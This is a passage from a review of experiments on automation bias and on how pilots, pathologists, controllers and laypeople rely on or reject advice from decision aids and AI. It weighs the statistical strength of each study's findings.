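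Imposing accountability had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same results, however, the researchers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. The finding also gives airlines no obvious way to make other pilots feel accountable.

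When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who acted on a false fire warning, for example, might sincerely report having seen other signs of fire. Asking people afterwards whether they checked an aid may therefore be misleading.

Experience does not reliably protect against these errors. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

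### A second person, training and a reminder

An obvious safeguard is to have a second person watch the instruments. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The task was similar to the previous one, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, another that they must check them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

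On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second person made no significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. The "Verify" reminder also didn't help.

Only the training about the errors had a significant effect. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned that they could check, a reduction of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as the other participants. The training may have helped only with wrong instructions because receiving an instruction could remind participants of what they had learned, whereas they had no such reminder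 when the aid failed to announce an event.

The effect of telling people that they must check was less certain. They followed an average of 3.31 wrong instructions, about half an error fewer than the group taught that they could check, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each training group had only 32 individuals or pairs, so the true effect could be anything from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about one and a half. The experiment gives no good reason to rely on such an order, but it doesn't prove that the order is useless.

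The test of whether a second person helps has a similar limitation. While monitoring the display, the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a real co-pilot's other duties. Pairs in a busy cockpit may well behave like this, but a colleague whose only job is to check the aid might do better. Researchers at NASA ran a companion study with pairs of pilots and also found automation bias, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

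### Failing to look or failing to believe

These experiments show that people follow wrong advice, but not whether they overlook the contradicting evidence or see it and trust the aid more. Jovchevski and colleagues call overlooking the evidence "weak" automation bias and trusting the aid over it "strong" automation bias. They see the weak form as plausibly a kind of negligence, whereas in the strong form the operator gives up his or her own judgement. The distinction also matters in practice, because making the gauges easier to read would help an operator who had not looked at them but not one who had read them and chosen to believe the computer.

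Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with a questionnaire. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an aircraft and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made this decision 18 times, with different figures for how often the computer and the gauges were right, and with an airport either near or far.

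The bias disappeared when the students were given both the computer's advice and the gauge readings. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. A similar questionnaire about a car with an engine warning gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably made commission errors because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they checked and discounted them.

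The average hides a difference between students, however. In the aircraft questionnaire, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which means that some students followed the gauges in about 12 of the 18 cases and others followed the computer in about 12. A few of those who preferred the computer might trust it over a gauge in a cockpit too. The questionnaire also gave students the exact reliability of each source, and they had nothing else to do while they decided, but real operators seldom have either advantage.

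Jovchevski and colleagues mention contrary findings from earlier work by Skitka's group. Participants in that work could easily see all the relevant data, and those who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a recommendation that the data contradicted. Perhaps belief matters most when the evidence is easy to see, and attention matters most when the evidence takes effort to find.

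In the flight task, the aid wrongly instructed students to act, while the gauges generally indicated that they should do nothing or take a different action. Some commission errors might therefore have come from a preference for action under uncertainty, whatever the source of the instruction. In the aircraft questionnaire, both sources recommended shutting down an engine, so this preference could not favour the computer.

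### Pathologists and an AI's mistakes

Recent experiments often use advice from artificial intelligence (AI). Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of automation bias and noted that research on workplaces with modern AI was still limited. In a 2023 experiment cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

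Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied reversals of correct first judgements in pathology. They asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The researchers used a working AI model and did not plant any errors. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

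The researchers set a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a method of DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. Of the 560 estimates with AI support, 38 went from correct in the first round to wrong after the expert saw wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to correct after correct advice.

The 38 reversals are about 7 per cent of the 560 aided estimates, close to the 6 to 11 per cent that Rosbach and colleagues quote from an earlier review of other medical fields. The share must be higher among cases in which a correct expert received wrong advice, because the 560 include many estimates for which the AI was right. But some experts might have gone from a correct estimate to a wrong one in the second round even without the AI, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. The study had no group that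 repeated the task unaided, so it cannot show how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

Counting reversals misses smaller changes, which Rosbach and colleagues analysed as anchoring, the tendency for a piece of information to pull a later judgement towards it. They fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate depends on the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

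If the expert first estimated 20 per cent and the AI gives 40, the final estimate, leaving out the constant, would be 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6 per cent. The expert has moved only part of the way towards the AI's answer, but far enough to cross the 25 per cent line. If the first estimate was right, the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent. With a first estimate of 60 per cent and an AI estimate of 80, the shift would be similar but would not count as a reversal, because the estimate would stay above 25 per cent.

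A weight of 0.44 may be reasonable. Averaging two independent, equally good estimates usually gives a better result than either alone, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work that treats a weight of about 0.5 as a rational use of such advice. However, the experts still moved towards the AI when its estimate was further from the truth than their own, which suggests a bias, although they moved less than when its advice was good.

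Participants made 19 reversals both with and without the ten-second limit, but the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. The reversed estimates were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few reversals and such large variation, this difference could be due to chance.

### When people reject good advice

The AI reduced the pathologists' average error overall, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. They might have improved further if they had been more willing to change their minds. Rosbach and colleagues observed that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept advice, right or wrong, that contradicted their first estimate, and did not consider automation bias the main bias in their study.

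Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring good advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards another person's advice, less than would usually be best. Jovchevski and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people see an algorithm make a mistake and then discount or override its later advice, even when it demonstrably performs better than they do. So the same error could make one operator too suspicious of an aid while another continues to trust it too much.

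Experiments with planted errors can easily miss underreliance. A student who ignored the monitoring aid completely would have followed none of its six wrong instructions and so made no commission errors. The harm would appear only in the 88 events with a correct prompt, of which students without the aid handled about eleven fewer than those with it. A remedy that reduces commission errors may do so only by making people use the aid less, so researchers also need to measure responses to good advice before calling the remedy an improvement.

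Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for no movement towards the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it completely. Their model predicts that a pathologist with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than an equally confident colleague with less than five. The score includes reliance on both good and bad advice, so the more experienced pathologist may avoid some of the AI's mistakes but also miss some of its corrections.

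## Experiments in which the aid left out something that mattered

Students using Skitka's monitoring aid could catch every wrong instruction by checking the gauges. Professional pilots in two other experiments had a harder task. The information on the screen was accurate, but the aid's suggestion did not account for the uncertainty of a weather forecast in one experiment and the traffic at an airport in the other. The pilots had to consider these factors themselves.

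### Thirty pilots and four storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 commercial hours. Each worked at a computer with two monitors. One showed a map with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the turbulence, altitudes, fuel and arrival time for each route. After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

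The researchers built three versions of the aid and gave each to ten pilots:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigational fix (a named point on the map) after another, and the computer filled in the fuel, the time and the best altitudes.
- The limits version kept the sketching tool and added a search. The pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
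- The automatic version had both tools, but each case opened with a suggested route already on the screen. The computer had found it with default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The pilot could accept it, keep the original plan or develop another.

The search treated forecasts as certain, so the computer rated a predicted gap between two storms as highly as clear air far from any storm.

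The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the same choice as the computer. For Cases 2 and 4, any route on the same side of the storm as the computer's counts as the same choice.

| Case | Computer's suggestion | Sketching | Limits | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Close past the north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North | 6 | 9 | 10 |
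| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over lay across the route, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nearly everyone with a search tool took the computer's route, which passed close to the edge of the storm. Six of the ten sketchers stayed further north. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.004).

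Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one point on the map. Once a sketcher's route reached a fix called DPR, he had to decide whether to begin turning south towards the destination or stay clear of the storm for another leg. He had to zoom in to decide, and could then see that the southern leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some sketchers then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with a search tool looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine.

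Both routes were reasonable, so the computer's suggestion did no harm here. But the researchers had made the same oversight as the pilots who accepted the suggestion, and admitted that, as designers, they had behaved like the pilots in the automatic group. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that this applied to Case 1.

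Case 2 favoured the pilots with a search tool. The storm cell to the south looked smaller, but a southern route had headwinds and a northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3 per cent more fuel. Three sketchers never opened the wind display, and this oversight led some of them to take the slower route. Seven of the ten pilots in the limits group did not open it either, but nine of the ten still flew north because the computer's search made up for this.

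### The route between two storms

The researchers chose Case 3, which used real weather data, because the aid's treatment of forecasts would lead to a poor suggestion. Two minutes after leaving Cheyenne for San Antonio, the pilot sees thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Some reach 43,000 feet, but the aircraft can climb only to 33,000. With the default limits, the computer suggests an eastern route that runs between two severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, so the two cells could grow together and close the gap.

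If a pilot raised both limits from "none" to "light", the computer suggested a more reasonable western route instead. The stricter default limits ruled out a route with a little rain or turbulence in the forecast but allowed one with severe storms on both sides. The aid had no criterion for how close a route came to a storm that might grow.

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the limits group and one sketcher. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the limits group, so the automatic group had not simply accepted what was on the screen.

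One pilot in the automatic group compared the suggested route with the original plan before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight. He chose the eastern route, but in the debriefing he said he would prefer the western one.

Layton and colleagues saw the same pattern in several pilots in this group. Their explanation was that these pilots rejected their own western route because of turbulence alone, without comparing the two routes on everything that mattered. Seeing no other plausible alternative, the pilots then fell back on the computer's suggestion without looking for a reason to reject it, and showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was.

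A pilot in the limits group also found moderate turbulence on a western route he had sketched, but he moved that part of the flight to a higher altitude to avoid it and eventually chose the route.

Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because these pilots had looked for alternatives. The word fits the outcome but doesn't help a designer decide what to change, and telling pilots to consider alternatives would not have helped those who already had. The researchers suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

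Pilots who had to do more of the work themselves sometimes chose poorly too. Only one of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose the eastern route, and he did so without a suggestion from the aid. He picked one fix at a time, starting with the one that took him further from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Another pilot who sketched his route went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

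Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four of ten pilots in one group and one of ten in the other. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30 per cent of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The automatic and limits groups differed by only one pilot, so there is no sign that it mattered whether the suggestion appeared without the pilot asking for it.

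The statistical evidence that the design changed pilots' choices is therefore much stronger for Case 1, where the suggestion was harmless, than for Case 3, where it was poor. The think-aloud records make the explanation for Case 3 plausible, but they cannot show how many of the four pilots would have gone west without the suggestion.

### When no route was right

In Case 4, a single storm near Dallas lay on the route from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Passing north of it saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel. But the storm was moving slowly north-east, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass storms on the upwind side. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and the other three kept to the original route at a higher altitude.

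These pilots disagreed about how much a wider margin mattered. One in the limits group saw the computer suggest the northern route twice, thought about how the storm might develop, and went south to be sure of avoiding it. A pilot in the sketching group noted that the storm was moving north but still went that way, because the storm was isolated and the northern route used less fuel. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right and concluded that an aid should let pilots build their own alternatives even if it also makes suggestions.

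The aid searched for the shortest route within the limits, so it suggested the northern route every time. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, but a difference of two could easily be due to chance. Case 4 therefore gives little evidence on whether a suggestion can change how pilots weigh time against safety.

### Dispatchers and the sources of brittleness

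*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a companion experiment that repeated the procedure with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and help crews revise them. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers the pilots and dispatchers together. It concludes that a suggestion can have a considerable effect if it appears while the person is still working out the problem, changing how they assess the situation as well as how they compare the options.

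Designers who know that an aid is brittle often leave the final decision to a person and rely on that person's expertise to catch its mistakes. But if the aid's suggestion has already influenced how a dispatcher reads the weather map, the dispatcher's judgement is no longer an independent check.

Smith and colleagues also listed four sources of brittleness. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, or they may deliberately simplify the task to save time or money or because the technology cannot do better. They may also misjudge how their system will behave in some situations, or implement a sound design incorrectly. The flight-planning aid is closest to deliberate simplification, since its designers knew that forecasts are uncertain but did not build that uncertainty into the search. Designers who simplify knowingly could at least warn users about what they left out.

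The experiment with dispatchers extends the finding to a second profession, but it is not independent confirmation because the same research group ran both experiments with the same aid.

### Eight pilots for each version

Zhang and colleagues named the 1997 paper as the work closest to their own, but they compared different kinds of help rather than increasing amounts of it. They divided their 32 pilots into four groups of eight. One group had only the plain table of airports, sorted by flying time. Another had recommendations, with the table sorted by the aid's score and highlighted in colour.

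The hints group had the coloured cells without recommendations and could also consult the table in normal flight. The combined group had the table and its hints in normal flight, and the recommendations appeared once there was an emergency.

In the Hamburg scenario, where the airport closes about an hour before the flight is due to land, the aid ignored traffic and recommended Hanover first and Düsseldorf third. It did not recommend Berlin, where the researchers had made the weather slightly worse so that Hanover would look attractive. Pilots who asked what their airline wanted learned that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

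The researchers had warned all the pilots that the aid used only the information in its table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. If a pilot brought up traffic or said he would ask air traffic control about it, the researchers told him that Hanover was running out of capacity. None of the pilots who were told this chose Hanover, so everyone who did choose it had not considered traffic.

| Version (8 pilots each) | Chose Hanover | Chose Berlin | Chose another airport | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
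|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hints only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots with the plain table. This ratio is very uncertain because there were so few pilots, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.92 to 39.18, includes 1 (no effect). The one-sided exact test gives p = 0.02, and a two-sided test would give 0.04. If one of the six pilots who chose Hanover with recommendations had thought of traffic and gone elsewhere, the one-sided p would have been 0.06. The ratios for hints only (four) and for the combination (three) were not statistically significant.

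The figures for Berlin are more convincing. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin, but none of those with recommendations did (two-sided exact test, p ≈ 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves some caution, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance and is good evidence of system-induced bias.

The recommendations version had a different sort order from the plain table, marked up to three airports and used coloured cells. Any of these features could have drawn attention away from Berlin, so the experiment does not show which one caused the shift.

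The evidence that recommendations stopped pilots from thinking of traffic is weaker than the figures for Hanover suggest. Five pilots with the plain table gave traffic as a reason, compared with two who had recommendations, a difference that could well be chance (two-sided p about 0.3). The other two pilots who avoided Hanover with the plain table preferred Berlin for different reasons, such as its shorter distance. They chose well but missed the same factor as the pilots who went to Hanover.

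The effect also appeared in only one of the three scenarios. In the heart-attack scenario, almost every pilot chose Casablanca with or without the recommendation. In the remaining scenario, an engine failure on a flight from Geneva to London, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the aid recommended. An aid can hardly shift choices towards an airport that almost everyone would pick without it, so these two scenarios are not evidence against the effect.

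The engine failure always came first, and the researchers intended the aid's good recommendation there to establish the pilots' trust. By the time pilots reached Hamburg, they had seen the aid recommend two airports they were willing to use. This is realistic, since an aid in regular service would usually be right. But pilots who saw the Hanover recommendation first might have been more suspicious of it.

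### A red cell with no recommendation

Four of the eight pilots in the hints group chose Hanover although nothing on their screens recommended it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the red highlight for slightly wet runways, which marked some airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain table saw the same runway report without the colour, and either remarked briefly that it was not critical or did not mention it.

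Many pilots who saw the highlight also judged the runway to be safe, but they found the colour hard to ignore. One said that red intuitively "doesn't look so good" to her, so she looked at Hanover even though she knew the braking action at Berlin was fine. Three of the eight pilots in the hints group looked for airports without highlights in this scenario, which put Berlin at a disadvantage. Hanover's traffic problem did not appear in the table.

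The highlight changed which airport these pilots looked at next, even when they disagreed with the highlight. So a designer who removes an aid's recommendations to leave the choice to the pilot may still influence it through the limits that control the colours.

The size of the red cell's effect is uncertain. The difference between four pilots and one could be due to chance, and the experiment had no version with the same hints but without the highlight on wet runways. The pilots' comments are the main evidence that the red cell had an effect.

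### Reasoning backward and forward

Zhang and colleagues distinguish backward from forward reasoning with an aid. In backward reasoning, a person starts with the recommended result and checks for evidence against it. In forward reasoning, a person starts with the situation, works out what matters and arrives at an option, which a recommendation can then support or contradict. The researchers expected recommendations to encourage backward reasoning and early hints to encourage forward reasoning.

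The results from the engine-failure scenario fit this expectation. All eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight in the hints group came up with options independently of the table's order. In the heart-attack scenario, some pilots who had used the aid in normal flight had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight pilots in the combined group used the recommendation to confirm a decision they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations.

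Pilots who had only recommendations decided no faster than those who had only hints, because they first had to verify a suggestion they were not prepared for. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided on Casablanca an average of 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

After the engine failure, pilots with AI features decided faster than those with the plain table, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both. The result for recommendations alone was again marginal. In the Hamburg scenario, the only one where recommendations led pilots to a worse choice, decision times did not differ noticeably because pilots were under no time pressure.

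The direction of reasoning explains the choices at Hamburg less well. All eight pilots with recommendations generated some options of their own, mostly by asking what the airline preferred or looking for familiar airports. Five also considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. Of the three who ignored the recommendations, two thought of traffic and went elsewhere. This suggests that ignoring the recommendations helped, but only three pilots did so, and they did so by choice. Pilots who prefer to think independently may also be more likely to remember traffic, whatever aid they use.

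The advantage of early hints is equally uncertain in this scenario. During normal flight, pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing. When Hamburg closed, they instead needed an airport near their destination, and their preparation helped little. The researchers could not tell from the recordings whether pilots with both features reasoned differently from those with recommendations alone. Three pilots in one group and six in the other chose Hanover, a difference that could be due to chance.

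In the 1994 experiment, the sketcher who chose the route between two storms reasoned forward from one fix to the next and arrived at the same poor route as the computer. Pilots in the automatic group generated alternatives but still returned to the computer's suggestion. Starting from the situation may make a pilot more likely to notice a missing factor, but the pilot must also compare whole options by the same standards.

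### Two small experiments, thirty years apart

The two experiments used different tasks, aids and generations of pilots, but in both, more pilots made the poor choice when the aid suggested it. In 1994, four of ten pilots did so with the automatic suggestion, compared with one of ten in the group without suggestions. In 2024, six of eight did so with recommendations, compared with one of eight in the group without them. An exact test that combines the two comparisons, stratified by experiment, gives a one-sided p of about 0.006. Both research teams had predicted the direction of the effect, which makes the agreement between the results more credible.

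This calculation uses the version with the largest effect in each experiment, so it probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. It also combines two kinds of comparison. The sketchers in 1994 had to find a route themselves, while the pilots with the plain table in 2024 saw the same airports and figures as the other pilots. Still, chance is a less likely explanation for the two results together than for the 1994 result alone.

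The share of pilots who chose Hanover shows what can happen when an aid omits something important, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday flying. Both teams chose situations in which the missing factor was decisive and the suggestion looked good at first glance. Such situations may be rare, and in most others the aid's advice would be sound.

The experiments also ended once the pilots had made a decision. In the 1994 experiment, pilots made a plan at a desk but did not fly it. On a real flight, they could have watched the storms develop and changed course, as one pilot in the limits group said he might have to do with his western route. The 2024 simulator was more realistic, with an Airbus flight model, a sidestick and the aid on a tablet beside the controls, but the pilots did not have to carry out the diversion. A crew on its way to Hanover would probably have heard from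 air traffic control that the airport was filling up. By then it would have used up time and fuel, and some of the alternatives might have filled up too.

Airliners also have two pilots, but Zhang and colleagues tested pilots one at a time because they are hard to recruit. A second pilot might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover. In Skitka's flight task, a second person made no significant difference, but those pairs were students reading gauges. Two pilots discussing where to land might do better, because only one of them has to think of the missing factor, or they might do no better if both start from the same recommendation.

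## Experiments that set the aid's priorities against the user's

The pilots who chose Hanover had overlooked a fact that would have mattered to them. A different conflict arises when a user and an aid have the same facts but weigh them differently. The user might adopt the aid's priorities without noticing, or reject its advice. A designer could try to avoid the conflict by giving the aid the user's priorities.

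### Risk scores in bail and loan decisions

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. Many American courts give judges a computer's estimate of that risk. Supporters assume that judges use the score to improve their own estimate without changing how they weigh risk against liberty. Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption online with 2,140 laypeople in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

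Earlier experiments had not settled the question. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The score might have changed the judges' estimates of each defendant's risk or the weight they gave to risk, and researchers could not tell which from the sentences alone.

Green and Chen therefore separated the estimate of risk from the decision to detain. They described the decision as the probability that a person detains a defendant, given the risk that person perceives. A score that only improves estimates leaves this probability unchanged at each level of perceived risk, so a change in it means that people have begun to weigh risk differently.

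The threshold formula for medical flags also applies to such a change. Suppose that without the score, a person detains defendants whose risk they judge to be above 50 per cent, and with the score, they detain those above 40 per cent. By the formula, the person has gone from treating a wrong release and a needless detention as equally bad to treating a wrong release as 1.5 times as bad. Their risk estimates could be perfectly accurate in both cases.

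In both settings that Green and Chen tested, seeing a risk score changed how participants weighed risk. In the bail cases, participants who saw the score reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. Decisions on government home improvement loans involve a trade-off between avoiding defaults and helping people on low incomes. In these cases, the score made participants more cautious at every level of perceived risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. Their risk estimates also became more accurate.

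One plausible reason is that the score quantified only one of the two aims. A diversion aid that shows minutes to landing but not hospital quality could have the same effect on a pilot, though Green and Chen did not study anything like a cockpit.

Green and Chen's participants were also not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen argue that the results may still apply to professionals, because judges show many of the same biases as laypeople, and experienced people in finance are still swayed by reminders of risk. For pilots, controllers and medics, the direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over than its size. They have trained for years to rank dangers, so a score may change their priorities less than those of someone recruited online to judge bail cases, who probably has no settled view. But an operator in an emergency has less time to notice that one number is dominating the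 decision.

Professionals don't always follow risk scores, either. Green and Chen cite evaluations from several jurisdictions in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions among real caseworkers and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If operators behave the same way, a score would shift their priorities mainly when it is extreme.

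### Controllers who received their own solutions

An air traffic controller can usually separate two aircraft on converging paths in several safe ways, for example by turning either one left or right. Controllers have their own habits, and they may reject a sound solution because they would have solved the problem differently. Strategic conformance is the degree to which an aid's apparent way of solving problems matches the user's. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, tested whether conformance makes controllers more willing to take an aid's advice. Westin (2017) gives the details in *Strategic Conformance*.

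Earlier projects had tried to build software that solves conflicts as controllers do, but they could not guarantee that its solutions would match a particular controller's. The researchers avoided this problem by not using such software. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, a few of them trainees, first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. The researchers made four versions of each scenario by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points, so each controller unknowingly solved the same conflict four times.

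Two weeks later, the controllers returned and received advice that they believed came from an automated system. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's solution that was also workable but differed in the choice of aircraft, the type of manoeuvre or its direction. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and they said afterwards that they had not recognized their own work.

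| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

The differences in acceptance (p = 0.005) and response time (p = 0.007) between a controller's own solution and a colleague's are unlikely to be due to chance. But heavy traffic raised acceptance by almost exactly the same amount. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that advice suits the people who accept it.

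Controllers may also have preferred their own solutions partly because those solutions were better. The geometry of the conflicts favoured some solutions over others, and Westin found that most controllers agreed on the basic geometry in conflicts of this kind. A contrasting solution would then often have come from the minority, and a controller might have had good reasons to like it less.

Controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions, possibly because they would no longer have chosen the turn they made a month earlier. When Westin compared individuals' repeated solutions to the same conflict, he found that they were consistent about the broad plan, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but not about the direction or size of a turn. This variation explains the rejections better than a general distrust of automation, which was Westin's first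 guess. To test that guess, he told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from a machine. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but they did not act on this preference in the simulator.

*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) reports a smaller experiment with nine trainees. The difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

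Replaying a solution copies what a controller did, which is only indirect evidence of the controller's priorities. Two controllers might turn the same aircraft to the right, one to save fuel and the other to leave more room, and then resolve the next conflict differently. An aid for everyday use would have to infer such priorities from past behaviour and apply them to new traffic.

### Machine-learned advice in MAHALO

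The MAHALO project, a European successor to this work, attempted that with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom 32 provided usable data. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own pattern, group advice came from a model trained on all the controllers' solutions, and optimized advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of the controllers' preferences.

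The table shows how strongly controllers agreed with each kind of advice in the two test scenarios.

| Site and scenario | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimized advice above personal and group advice |
| Italy, B | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimized advice above group advice |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group advice above optimized advice |

Personal advice thus did clearly better than optimized advice in one case out of four and clearly worse in another. In the Italian scenario A, controllers even tended to rate the optimized advice as closer to their own way of working than the advice modelled on them. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes an advisory system more acceptable, but these results are too mixed to support that conclusion.

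The personal models were weak. The researchers had too little data to train one for each controller, so they built them from patterns in six solutions per scenario. Most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, which way and how far. The optimized advice also differed between the sites, aiming to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. The required minimum is 5.

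That distance mattered more than the label on the advice. The researchers split the controllers at each site by how close their usual margin was to the one the optimized advice aimed for. In the Italian scenario B, when the screen explained the advice fully, the closer half typically left the margin as it was and the other half changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. Across seven measures and twelve conditions, 11 of the 84 such comparisons were significant, where chance alone would produce about four. All but one of the 11 favoured the controllers with the closer margin.

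Showing the intended distance did not persuade those who disagreed with it. If anything, it helped them notice the disagreement. The researchers suggest letting controllers set the margin themselves and having the aid optimize everything else.

### Triage aids tuned to a medic

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has gone further in trying to measure priorities. Its In the Moment programme concerns medical triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first. The programme targets difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, rather than tasks with a clear right answer (DARPA, 2025). Its researchers build aids that decide as a particular person would, then ask whether that person would let the aid take over.

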